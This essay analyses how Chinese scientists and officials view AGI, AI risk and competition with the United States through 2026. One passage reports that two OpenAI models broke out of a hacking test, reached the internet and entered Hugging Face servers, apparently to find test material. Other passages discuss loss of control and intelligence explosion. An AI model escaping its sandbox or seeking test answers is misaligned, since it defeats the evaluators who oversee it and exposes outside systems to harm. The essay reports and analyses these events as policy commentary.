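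Zheng and Zhu define AGI somewhat differently. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Zheng divided the development of AI into four stages (Song and Chen, 2025, *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态*). In the first, people gave machines rules, and in the second, they chose which features of the data mattered. AI is now in the third, in which models learn directly from the data. In the fourth, which Zheng equates with AGI, a person will give a machine a goal, and the machine will perceive and understand the world as people do to achieve it. Zhu wants an AI that can also set its own tasks, guided by its own values.

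Not all of them expect a long wait. Yao said at the same conference that AGI was arriving faster than anticipated, according to Yicai's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. But that December he said at a robotics contest that embodied AI still relied heavily on imitation and lacked a grasp of physical cause and effect, GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi Academician* (2025) reported. Yao seems to expect AGI fairly soon but not to think robots are close to it.

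### Scarce chips, many factories and an old conviction

Qian gives three reasons why this theory has become popular in China. The first is the shortage of chips. If AGI depends mainly on automating software research, the country with the most computing power will probably reach it first, so Chinese researchers have an incentive to favour theories in which chips matter less and there is time to catch up. The second is manufacturing, since a country with many factories and robots can collect physical experience that others can't. The third is that many of the scientists sincerely believe the theory. Qian suspects that the three reasons reinforced one another, and thinks American theories suit American strengths in the same way.

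At least some Chinese scientists believed in embodied AI before Washington restricted chip exports in 2022. Zhang Bo had been working on it for decades, and *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces the field in China to a laboratory that opened at Tsinghua in 1988. The chip shortage therefore can't explain the idea's origin, though it may explain why it spread.

The theory doesn't remove China's need for chips either. Zheng and colleagues say that training the large models behind embodied AI takes thousands of advanced processors, and that the robots also need efficient chips. The manufacturing advantage is easier to see. Local governments pay for training camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, some controlled remotely by people. One centre in Shanghai aimed to collect 10 million pieces of physical data by the end of 2025.

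### The route to the Five-Year Plan

According to Qian, the theory reached China's leaders from people below them, partly through academics' reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing, public data and science. Qian's most direct example of influence is Zheng's lecture to the Politburo. The March 2026 Five-Year Plan then mentioned embodied AI in the same sentence as exploring paths to AGI (通用人工智能).

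But officials already had their own reasons to support robots. The industry ministry issued guidance on humanoid robots in November 2023, and embodied AI appeared in Premier Li Qiang's work report in March 2025, a month before Zheng's lecture. Qian accepts that the government probably backs embodied AI because of low birth rates and a shrinking workforce. The scientists may have persuaded the leadership that robots could lead to AGI, but they didn't need to persuade it to fund robots.

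According to Hannas and colleagues, China's National Library of Standards issued a guide to grading embodied AI in October 2024 that makes AGI the highest grade. The guide is evidence of what specialists think, but only weak evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

### A long contest without a sprint

A leader who accepted the embodied theory could want AGI without seeing it as a race to a finish line. Robots would improve gradually as they entered more factories and homes, and one country might never suddenly pull ahead. Spreading AI through the economy would also be work on AGI. Hannas and colleagues say that in China's view "the one entails the other". Beijing's focus on applications and its willingness to wait for Huawei's chips are therefore good evidence that it isn't sprinting towards AGI, but weaker evidence that it doesn't want AGI.

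This leader is hard to tell apart from one who only wants robots to replace missing workers, since both would subsidise the same factories. Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment won't lead to AGI automatically, and that it is hard to tell how much of the research will do more than improve robots. A leader who wants AGI should be more patient with basic research, but Zheng's team doesn't find much patience. They complain that China lacks steady, long-term funding for the theory of embodied learning, and that some industrial projects have to show quick results with little money or time.

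Countries could also compete if progress is slow. Zheng and colleagues want China to lead "the global race for embodied intelligence". Zhu said in January 2025 that the race to AGI was even more a struggle to control the narrative (translated in CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, 2025). An early lead might even grow, because robots on a network can share what each one learns, and the country with the most robots would collect the most experience. Beijing could see this as a race that China is well placed to win by building and using robots over many years. A crash programme to train one enormous model wouldn't help much.

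### Coding agents and changes of mind in 2026

Chinese labs are automating software and AI research regardless of the scientists' theories. The Shanghai Innovation Institute's system for finding new network designs, MiniMax's AI-written code and Z.ai's plans for self-training all resemble the American software loop more than the embodied one. Qian therefore warns American labs not to be reassured by Chinese talk of robots. If the software loop works, China could end up in a fast race that its leaders hadn't planned.

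Some scientists have also moved closer to the American view. In statements CSET's researchers collected, Huang Tiejun described language models as "static emergence based on big data" and called for combining them with embodied and brain-inspired AI. But in an early 2026 interview, translated in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he says the path to AGI has been found, and that it is to extend next-token prediction, the method behind language models, to every kind of data. He thinks AGI already exists "to a certain extent".

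Huang's main evidence is BAAI's own model, Emu3, which handles text, images, video and robot actions by this one method. On a test of robot tasks, it did as well as models designed for robotics. He says a larger version began to predict how physical scenes change. Huang remains interested in the physical world, but he now treats it mainly as a source of data for a method that already works. He wants to train models on scientific measurements and the properties of materials, and Huanqiu reported that in June 2026 he was still calling for training in more realistic environments.

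Tang has changed his emphasis too. He used to argue that human-level AI had to be "embodied in the world". At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, he said that AI must first combine its senses and complete long tasks on phones and computers, and that "only then can AI achieve embodiment", in ChinaTalk's translation. His priorities for Z.ai in July included self-training but not robots.

Both men build large models, and their own results probably influenced them at least as much as American advances did. In 2026, Zhu was still presenting Tongtong as the first AGI agent. The change matters most if it spreads to the scientists who brief the leadership. Officials who came to expect AI to speed up its own development would have much less reason to wait for Chinese chips.

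## Official fears about AI and Party control

In September 2026 China's minister of state security warned that AI could endanger the country's political order. Two months later the Party's theory journal published a warning that AI could endanger humanity. People who hope Beijing will agree to slow down can cite both warnings, as can people who think it takes AI seriously enough to race, but the warnings concern different dangers. Chinese officials may have any of three fears, each of which calls for a different policy: that AI will weaken the Party's rule, that foreign governments or attackers will use it against China, or that it will escape human control.

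### Chen Yixin on political stability

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September he published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), an outlet of the country's internet regulator. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen named six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (The News International, 2026) reports that he saw an immediate risk to the Party's grip on power, but this is a foreign newspaper's paraphrase, so the milder account is safer to rely on.

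The Party ranks political security, which includes its own hold on power, above every other kind of national security. A security minister writing about any powerful new technology would likely raise it, and officials have written about the internet in similar terms for years. So the warning is sincere enough, but it doesn't show that Chen expects anything like AGI.

Chen isn't in the Politburo, but he probably wasn't speaking only for himself. Sacha Halter, who translated the essay into French for *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), points out that Chen invokes Xi's thinking on cyber power and repeats phrases from Xi's speech at the Shanghai AI conference in July. Such borrowing is partly routine, but a minister who follows Xi's wording this closely is unlikely to be contradicting him.

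Catherine Thorbecke's essay in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), came out just after Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed to "pace the frontier" and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Thorbecke wrote that China rejected what it saw as American "fearmongering". She thinks Beijing is more immediately worried about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue machines. Halter similarly finds that Chinese leaders and technology bosses had said little about runaway AI, and that the Party worried more about losing political control.

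Beijing could therefore warn about AI and refuse to slow down in the same week without contradicting itself. Existing models can already produce rumours and fake videos, so slowing the development of better ones would protect the Party little, and less than controlling how people use them. China's registration rules cover models that can "shape public opinion", and companies must label AI-generated content. Neither rule limits how powerful a model a company may train.

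Nor do the censors treat the idea of an AI catastrophe as taboo. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated a Global Times report that another state outlet, Guangming Online, ran three days before Chen's essay. It told Chinese readers that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. (Chinese newspapers may also enjoy reporting that Americans are frightened of their own products.)

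### Foreign rivals and attackers

Chen set out his fears about foreign powers in *Qiushi* on 15 April. Party members generally treat what appears there as political guidance, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026). Trivium China lists the six threats in the article: subversion backed from abroad, coercion by a hegemonic power, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the great-power contest over technology. Chen discussed AI in connection with the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. He wrote that its use in finding targets, supporting decisions and running combat operations showed "the tremendous impact of AI on future warfare and human civilization".

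Chen's article is the best official evidence that someone senior fears falling behind in AI. But the systems that worried him already exist, and none requires human-level intelligence. His concerns are a reason to give the army better AI soon, but he does not argue for reaching AGI first.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos then made civilian AI look like a weapon too. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws, including ones the software's makers don't know about, so its users can protect their own systems or break into other people's. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the White House was alarmed enough to set up what amounts to a licensing system for frontier models.

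Beijing had reason to worry about Mythos both because an American company had it and because a Chinese company would probably soon have a similar model. In June, Tang Jie of Z.ai told Musk on X that China would match Mythos before the end of the year. Chinese state-owned companies have notoriously poor cybersecurity, as one of ChinaTalk's contributors points out, so they might be among the first victims if anyone could download such a model.

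Some Chinese scientists had already warned about this kind of attack. In April Andrew Yao and Ya-qin Zhang met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers at the Royal Society in London. They signed a statement warning that groups with limited technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from the Tsinghua institute that Zhang founded. They wanted governments to cooperate against this danger and against the use of AI to make biological weapons.

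Officials also began to talk more about prevention. In June, a week after Anthropic first released its Fable model, NDRC vice minister Zhou Haibing summarised Xi's message on AI safety for reporters. He said China would control risks, strengthen prevention and explore cooperation on supervising AI. The NDRC is the planning agency that coordinates AI+, so the same agency was promoting AI and passing on Xi's concerns about it.

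### What changed after Mythos

The talks that officials held in June and July about limiting foreign access to Chinese models were the most direct response to Mythos. Reuters reported that future models might be "barred from public release or restricted to domestic use", ChinaTalk notes. Its contributors imagined three things that could happen when a Chinese lab built a model as capable as Mythos:

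- The lab releases the model openly, as Chinese labs usually do.
- Ministries and trusted companies get it first and use it to repair their own systems, much as Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos.
- The state keeps it secret.

Three contributors thought early access for trusted users was the most likely outcome, or tied for most likely, at 45% to 65%. One of them argued that the benefits of openness are spread thinly, while the harms fall on a security state that doesn't want to hand out hacking tools. A fourth contributor, Irene Zhang, put the odds of secrecy at 45%. Zhang cited China's history of hidden strategic projects and noted that nobody outside the country knows with confidence how much computing power it has.

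So far Chinese labs have mostly done the first. ChinaTalk found that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out with no visible scrutiny, and that the government didn't seem to check new models for dangerous skills in hacking or biology. Z.ai then released the weights of GLM-5.3. In September, Zhou Li reported in an essay for a Beijing reading club that this model had scored 84.5 on part of CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws. That was the best result in the world, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5.

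One test doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can break into real systems as well as Mythos can. But a regulator determined to restrict access to such skills would have looked closely at a score like that, and anyone can now download the model. Zhou Li presents its openness as an achievement that challenges the closed business model of American companies. Officials may have approved the release in private, since developers talk to regulators regularly. In public, at least, Mythos had affected officials' discussions more than their rules.

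### Zeng Yi on superintelligence

Fear of losing control of AI itself also appears in Party publications. On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily* published a conversation between Peng Fei, one of its commentators, and Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. Zeng thinks AGI could be a useful tool but is much more worried about superintelligence.

Zeng argued that present safety methods, such as training an AI on people's reactions to its answers, probably won't keep a superintelligence in line with human wishes. He hoped instead that it could develop moral intuition and empathy of its own. He wanted an international body with real power to coordinate AI governance, and he warned against an "arms race". In the *People's Daily* text, he said he would rather slow down a little and make safety solid than rush and lead humanity into a danger from which it can't recover.

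Few statements in a Party newspaper have favoured slowing down so clearly, but this one was a scholar's opinion. China Daily ran the interview in English the next month as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily the paper's own. Still, its editors chose to publish it, and a *People's Daily* commentator had asked the questions.

The advice was also aimed partly at other countries. Peng complained that some developed countries were pushing ahead at full speed, and Zeng replied that such countries had a particular duty not to develop superintelligence blindly. No central Chinese plan has made superintelligence a goal, so Beijing could endorse Zeng's advice without giving anything up. The advice would be more significant if it applied to AGI, or to the self-improvement research that Chinese companies are already doing.

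Zeng's own concern is hard to doubt. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July, he said that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed, and that people must not forget their responsibility to control it. The Chinese news site 观察者网 used the first remark as the headline of its article, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

### The *Qiushi* warning

Party journals sent mixed messages about this danger during 2026. In June, Yang Jianlei, who sees AI as a production tool, wrote in *Hongqi Wengao* that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. In July, a commentator writing in *Qiushi* under the pen name Wen Ping used the title to call for technology to remain people's tool forever. Sinocism translated the commentary.

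Later that month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills. They had reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. On 24 July a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, signed Zhong Yan, compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. The commentary cited the scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will escape control completely. It also quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines, but concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk.

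The warning in *Qiushi* itself came on 16 November. As jacquesthibs summarises it, AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. In English, the term usually means that AI improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people. Some Chinese readers take the Chinese term, 智能爆发, more loosely as an "intelligence burst". 爆发 means an eruption or an outbreak, and the literal word for an explosion is 爆炸. On the looser reading, the phrase might only mean that AI is getting better very quickly, but the threat to human survival is alarming either way.

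How far the *Qiushi* piece binds officials depends on whose view it expresses. The journal prints Xi's speeches, articles by ministers such as Chen, and commentaries under pen names, which carry different weight. Sheehan judges the piece to be the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. That could be true even if it is only the journal's own opinion, since editors can test new language before the leadership has decided anything. The piece also doesn't call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs points out.

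Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen three days later and, by Trump's account, agreed on guardrails for AI. The editors could have been preparing officials for that, though by then they had plenty of other reasons to write about the subject.

Xi's own published language is milder. He has listed technology getting out of control among the risks of new industries, and in July he said AI must always remain under human control. A Party journal can now print that AI might threaten human survival, but that does not amount to Xi telling officials to act on it.

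### How fear could lead to restraint or to a race

Anyone who warns that AI could pursue its own goals and threaten humanity must think it might become extraordinarily powerful. The November warning is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that Beijing sees AI as just another general-purpose technology, like electricity. If China's leaders came to share the journal's view, they would also move closer to the belief that drives a race.

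How China's leaders responded to such fears would depend partly on what they expected the United States to do. They would have a reason to negotiate if they thought both countries could be persuaded to stop. But if they thought Americans would go ahead regardless, they might decide that a dangerous technology was safer in Chinese hands. Mao's government built nuclear weapons largely because it feared American ones. Irene Zhang suspects that if Beijing came to see AI as a comparable source of national power, it would be tempted to copy that programme's secrecy.

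American companies have shown that developers can fear AI and still build it quickly. Amodei, Altman and Musk all warned about its dangers while building some of the most powerful models in the world.

Chinese writers also combine the two. In August the *People's Daily* published an essay on Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily. Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong, of a Fujian research centre on Xi's political thought, wrote that speed without stability is reckless. They also wrote that AI is increasingly winner-takes-all, because users and developers get locked into one system, and that being a step slow could put a country on the defensive. Their argument is closer than anything in Xi's published speeches to the view that being early is decisive. But people make the same argument about phone operating systems, and Chen and Li are provincial theorists. They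 recommended financial support, wider use of AI and better risk management rather than a crash programme.

Zhong Yan also argued on *Qiushi*'s website that the response to the danger must on no account be to refuse to develop or use AI, and he called for faster progress on regulation. He blamed the OpenAI incident on America's market-led approach and criticised the European Union for regulating too strictly. His readers could easily have concluded that China had the balance about right.

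Meng Fanzhe even used the incident to defend open models in the *People's Daily* on 6 August. Safety restrictions had stopped several closed models from helping Hugging Face's engineers analyse the attack, so the engineers finished the analysis with a copy of China's GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Meng argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can look for hidden dangers. Officials were discussing limits on access to Chinese models that summer, but the Party's main newspaper still published an argument for openness.

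Meng's examples of regulation included the labelling rules and a mandatory national standard that officials had ordered for the security of AI agents. The standard responds to a real danger of losing control, because an agent with too much access can do unintended damage. But it covers how companies use agents and doesn't limit how capable their models may be.

China's policy so far is to keep developing AI while controlling how people use it. The rules on registration and labelling are what one would expect from a government worried about its own authority. Fear of foreign power helps explain the push for Chinese chips and the talks about keeping the best models at home. A government mainly afraid of losing control of AI would more likely limit the training of very powerful models or require safety tests before release. China has no publicly known limit on training, and no such tests were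 visible when Kimi K3 came out.

Fear has not led China to rush towards AGI either. If officials most feared an American lead, they would be unlikely to have left hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong. A secret project could exist, and ChinaTalk's contributors take the possibility seriously, but the country's few star researchers are a close-knit group and would be difficult to hide.

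Even leaders who want to respond to the danger need advice from people who understand it. One ChinaTalk contributor points out that everyone who knows enough to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. Scientists who run or advise labs may play down a risk if taking it seriously would limit their own work.

Z.ai's next model may show how seriously officials take the *Qiushi* warning. The company has been raising money partly for recursive self-improvement, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. If officials treat the warning as an instruction, they would at least want to inspect that work before the company releases the result for anyone to download.

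## What Beijing tells other governments about AI competition

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should win the advantage in AI. Fifteen months later he told foreign leaders in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Diplomatic speeches are poor evidence of what a government privately believes, because officials write them to influence other governments. They are more useful for learning what Beijing wants from those governments and how much it will give in return.

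### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke on 17 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, China's largest annual AI event. He had not attended in person before, although the conference began in 2018, according to *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026). The day before his speech, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to set up a World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (ABC News, 2026).

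In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and asks four questions. The first is "How to get along with thinking machines?" The others are how to stay safe when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can deal with ethical problems, and how everyone can benefit from AI when the gap between countries keeps widening.

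The first question sounds as if Xi had human-level AI in mind, especially in Xinhua's Chinese text, where it begins "when machines start to think" (当机器开始思考). But he doesn't pursue the idea, and he never mentions AGI or superintelligence. He answers that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and always under human control. He also says that the faster AI advances, the sooner governments must improve their measures against losing control of it (防范失控). He asks for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, much as he had at home, but not for a slowdown or any limit on how powerful models may become.

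The press made parts of the speech sound stronger than they were. The South China Morning Post headline *Xi Jinping says ‘one country’ cannot monopolise AI* (2026) uses "monopolise", a verb Xi didn't use. He contrasted the "solo performance" with a "symphony of international cooperation". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is Beijing's usual complaint about American export controls, though he named no country. This was his most specific request to other governments, and granting it would directly help Chinese companies.

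Xi's offers were modest. Over five years, China will give developing countries 5,000 training places, build AI application centres with six regional groups, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU. The training amounts to 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight per member of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries.

Xi promised even less on open-source models. His speech urges countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", but it doesn't commit China to letting its companies keep releasing their models. *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says he presented open-source models as a global public good. However, the "international public goods" he credits China with providing in the speech are diplomatic ones, such as a UN resolution, a plan for training and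 WAICO.

### The memory behind "historical injustice"

Xi also called for help for the Global South to prevent "new historical injustice in AI" (新的历史不公). The phrase appears to refer to poor countries that might miss out on the technology. Analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) also linked it to a long-standing Chinese story about the harm of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions.

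In this story, China led the world in invention for centuries but missed the industrial revolution. During the First Opium War (1839–1842), Britain used steam-powered warships against a Chinese navy that had none. Over the next hundred years, foreign powers took territory and trading privileges from China. Chinese leaders often sum up the lesson as 落后就要挨打, "those who fall behind get beaten".

*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places Chinese AI policy in a long tradition of treating science as a main engine of development and state-building. It describes a Beijing subway station that opened in 1984, early in Deng Xiaoping's reforms. One of the station's murals shows papermaking, printing, the compass and gunpowder, China's "Four Great Inventions".

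This memory gives China's leaders a powerful reason not to miss AI, but that is different from believing they must build AGI first. The disaster came from missing a revolution altogether, not from being second. Germany and the United States industrialised decades after Britain and still became great powers. China came late to the internet, the last invention on Xi's list, and built some of the world's largest internet companies. Someone who thinks about AI in these terms could be desperate to keep up but fairly relaxed about who gets there first. However, none of these technologies let its first owner stop everyone else from catching up. If Xi came to believe that AGI would, the memory of falling behind would make him more anxious to be first.

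### Initiatives and talks before Shenzhen

Much of Xi's message was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced in Beijing in October 2023, the same week Washington tightened its controls on AI chips. The initiative opposed "technological monopolies" and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI.

When Xi met Joe Biden in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first notable agreement with the United States on AI, and it covered only that decision. Neither country was known to be planning to hand the decision to AI, so they probably gave up little by agreeing. The agreement showed that Beijing could accept a specific limit on how it uses AI, but not that it would accept a limit on how capable its AI becomes.

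In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation that became WAICO, and China published an action plan for global AI governance. Three days earlier the Trump administration had released its own AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*, which made it easy for Chinese diplomats to present their country as the cooperative one.

AI then became a regular subject of talks between Xi and Trump. After their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said that AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chips had been on the agenda, The Next Web reported. Yet neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

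The U.S. and Chinese governments made more progress in Washington in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed a new channel for handling AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

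The two governments disagreed about what to call the technology. Trump had decided to call all AI "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Xi had agreed to use the new term. On 26 September a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). China's list of outcomes describes the same dialogue and channel but uses the term 人工智能 (artificial intelligence).

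The spokesperson added that AI was still advancing and that countries could "seek consensus in light of how the process may evolve". The spokesperson tactfully avoided adopting Trump's word, and the reply reveals very little about Beijing's view of superintelligence in the usual sense.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Xi and Trump met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The American side announced an agreement on AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum". It reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but hadn't gone into what it meant. Given how Trump uses the word, he may have meant AI in general.

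The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

China's account of the meeting between Xi and Trump includes one sentence from Xi on AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the official English version, in which Xi says the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. This was a proposal, and Xinhua's Chinese version doesn't include it in the separate paragraph on what the two sides agreed. That paragraph mentions an action plan for stable relations but not AI. Neither version mentions guardrails or military AI.

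Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. Chinese summaries leave out a great deal, and Beijing had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons two years earlier. But Beijing can more easily back out of a promise that only Washington has announced. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

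In the Chinese account, Trump also asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and 超级智能 (superintelligence). Researchers who measure Beijing's interest in superintelligence by counting that word in state media will now have to exclude quotations from Trump.

Xi's appeals for safety carry little risk for him while Trump opposes regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes a similar contrast at the September summit. Xi may sincerely want a strict agreement, but he hasn't yet had to decide whether to accept one that would constrain Chinese companies.

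The contest over chips also continued despite the guardrails. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead, and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

### Open models as foreign policy

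Chinese companies' free models give Beijing something to offer countries that can't afford the best American ones. At a UN meeting on AI a week before Xi's speech, Chinese officials promoted these models as a way to narrow the gap in access, while American officials warned against too much regulation. Foreign customers had also just seen that they could lose access to closed models when, according to AsiaOne, the US government abruptly pulled Anthropic's most advanced models in June over security concerns. A company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides.

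A country that builds its services on Chinese models may later buy Chinese cloud computing or adopt Chinese technical standards. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote the day before Xi's speech that China wanted to build "another order" around open-source AI. The United States has its own coalitions, including Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of AI technology and critical minerals. By July, 35 countries had backed an American statement on AI, compared with 29 in WAICO. Only Kazakhstan had joined both. Signing up requires little of a government, so these numbers are a poor measure of influence.

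Open models can also weaken the American labs. The labs pay for research partly by charging for access to their models, and they can't charge as much when a free one is nearly as good. Beijing may not have planned this, but it makes openness useful for catching up as well as for winning friends and customers.

### Two explanations for denouncing a race

One explanation for Beijing's diplomacy is that it is sincere. If so, China's leaders don't expect any country to win AI outright, and they are competing for markets, standards and influence. Such competition can be fierce. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that China intends to "lead the world" in both AI technology and standards. But the competition has no set end, and the second country to build a given model can still do well.

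The other explanation is that China is behind. A country losing a race has good reason to say nobody should race, to demand the technology it lacks, and to give away products that reduce the front-runner's income. It might do all this while trying as hard as it can to catch up.

China did something similar with nuclear weapons. In July 1963, while building its own bomb, it denounced the nuclear test ban treaty between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as a fraud that protected their monopoly, and called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons. It tested its bomb in October 1964 and repeated the call the same day. The Chinese government may well have wanted a world without nuclear weapons, but its appeals were not evidence that it had stopped trying to build its own.

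Most of the diplomatic record fits both explanations. The attacks on monopoly, the complaints about export controls, the inexpensive aid, WAICO and the open models would all help a country seeking customers as much as one trying to catch up. Beijing's rejection in September of American calls to slow AI development also fits both. A government that expects no decisive winner would see a slowdown as a needless delay to AI's benefits, while one racing from behind would worry that a slowdown would lock in the American lead.

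Beijing's refusal of most H200 chips fits the first explanation much better, since a government secretly racing to build AGI would have wanted them. Bessent, who has no reason to make China look relaxed, described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chip industry. China could still be trying to catch up over a longer period, in which case its complaints about export controls may be partly tactical.

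The second explanation better accounts for the talks officials held in June and July about limiting foreign access to China's best models. A country that had used openness to make up for being behind would need it less as it caught up. If Beijing valued openness mainly for the goodwill and customers it brings, reconsidering would be odd just as Chinese models became good enough to attract more of both. But worries about hacking would be reason enough for the talks under either explanation, and Z.ai was still able to release GLM-5.3 openly afterwards.

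## The charge that American AGI scenarios project their own thinking onto China

Many of the Americans who warn about a race with China believe that AGI is near and will be decisive. Critics say they have assumed, without checking, that China's leaders believe the same. Intelligence analysts call this error mirror-imaging, which the encyclopedia article *Cognitive traps for intelligence analysis* defines as assuming that the people being studied think like the analysts. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles on such errors that he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Analysts are most tempted to make this error when they know little about a foreign government and so assume it would do what their own would.

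In May 1998 India surprised the CIA by testing nuclear weapons, although its new governing party had campaigned openly for a stronger nuclear policy. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the inquiry, blamed an "everybody thinks like us" mindset. American officials thought testing would do India more harm than good, and assumed Indian leaders agreed. This mirror-imaging made India's government look more cautious than it was. So Americans who regard AI as an ordinary technology can project that view onto Beijing, just as hawks can project theirs.

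### What the American texts assume

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. American writers disagree about whether Beijing already believes these things or will come to believe them.

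Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts all three in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays from June 2024. But in the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he doesn't claim that Beijing had already accepted them. He writes about what will happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", and admits that he does not know the Party's intentions. He says America should still "operate under the assumption that we will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort", because the advances he expects to alert Washington should alert Beijing too.

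Aschenbrenner's prediction is close to a textbook case of mirror-imaging, since he infers a foreign government's reaction from his own government's. It could still be correct. The reference entry *Mirror Imaging* points out that analysts can wrongly assume a rival shares their values as well as their beliefs, but Aschenbrenner thinks the Party's values are nothing like America's. He expects the two governments to agree only about what AGI is worth.

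*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes in more detail how China's leader changes his mind. At first he prefers factories to software companies, which he distrusts. In mid-2026, hawks in the Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI. He begins to nationalise AI research, brings the best researchers together in a fictional company called DeepCent, and sends it most of the country's new chips. Chinese spies steal an American model. American officials in the story believe that if they stop they will "catastrophically lose to China". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a hostile essay that treats the scenario as science fiction, quotes this line.

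Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against Racing to AGI* that Kokotajlo and his co-authors predict a race but don't endorse one. The fictional Chinese leader in Kokotajlo's scenario begins with views quite like those in Xi's published speeches. American thinking enters the scenario at the turning point, when he adopts a belief that was already common in San Francisco.

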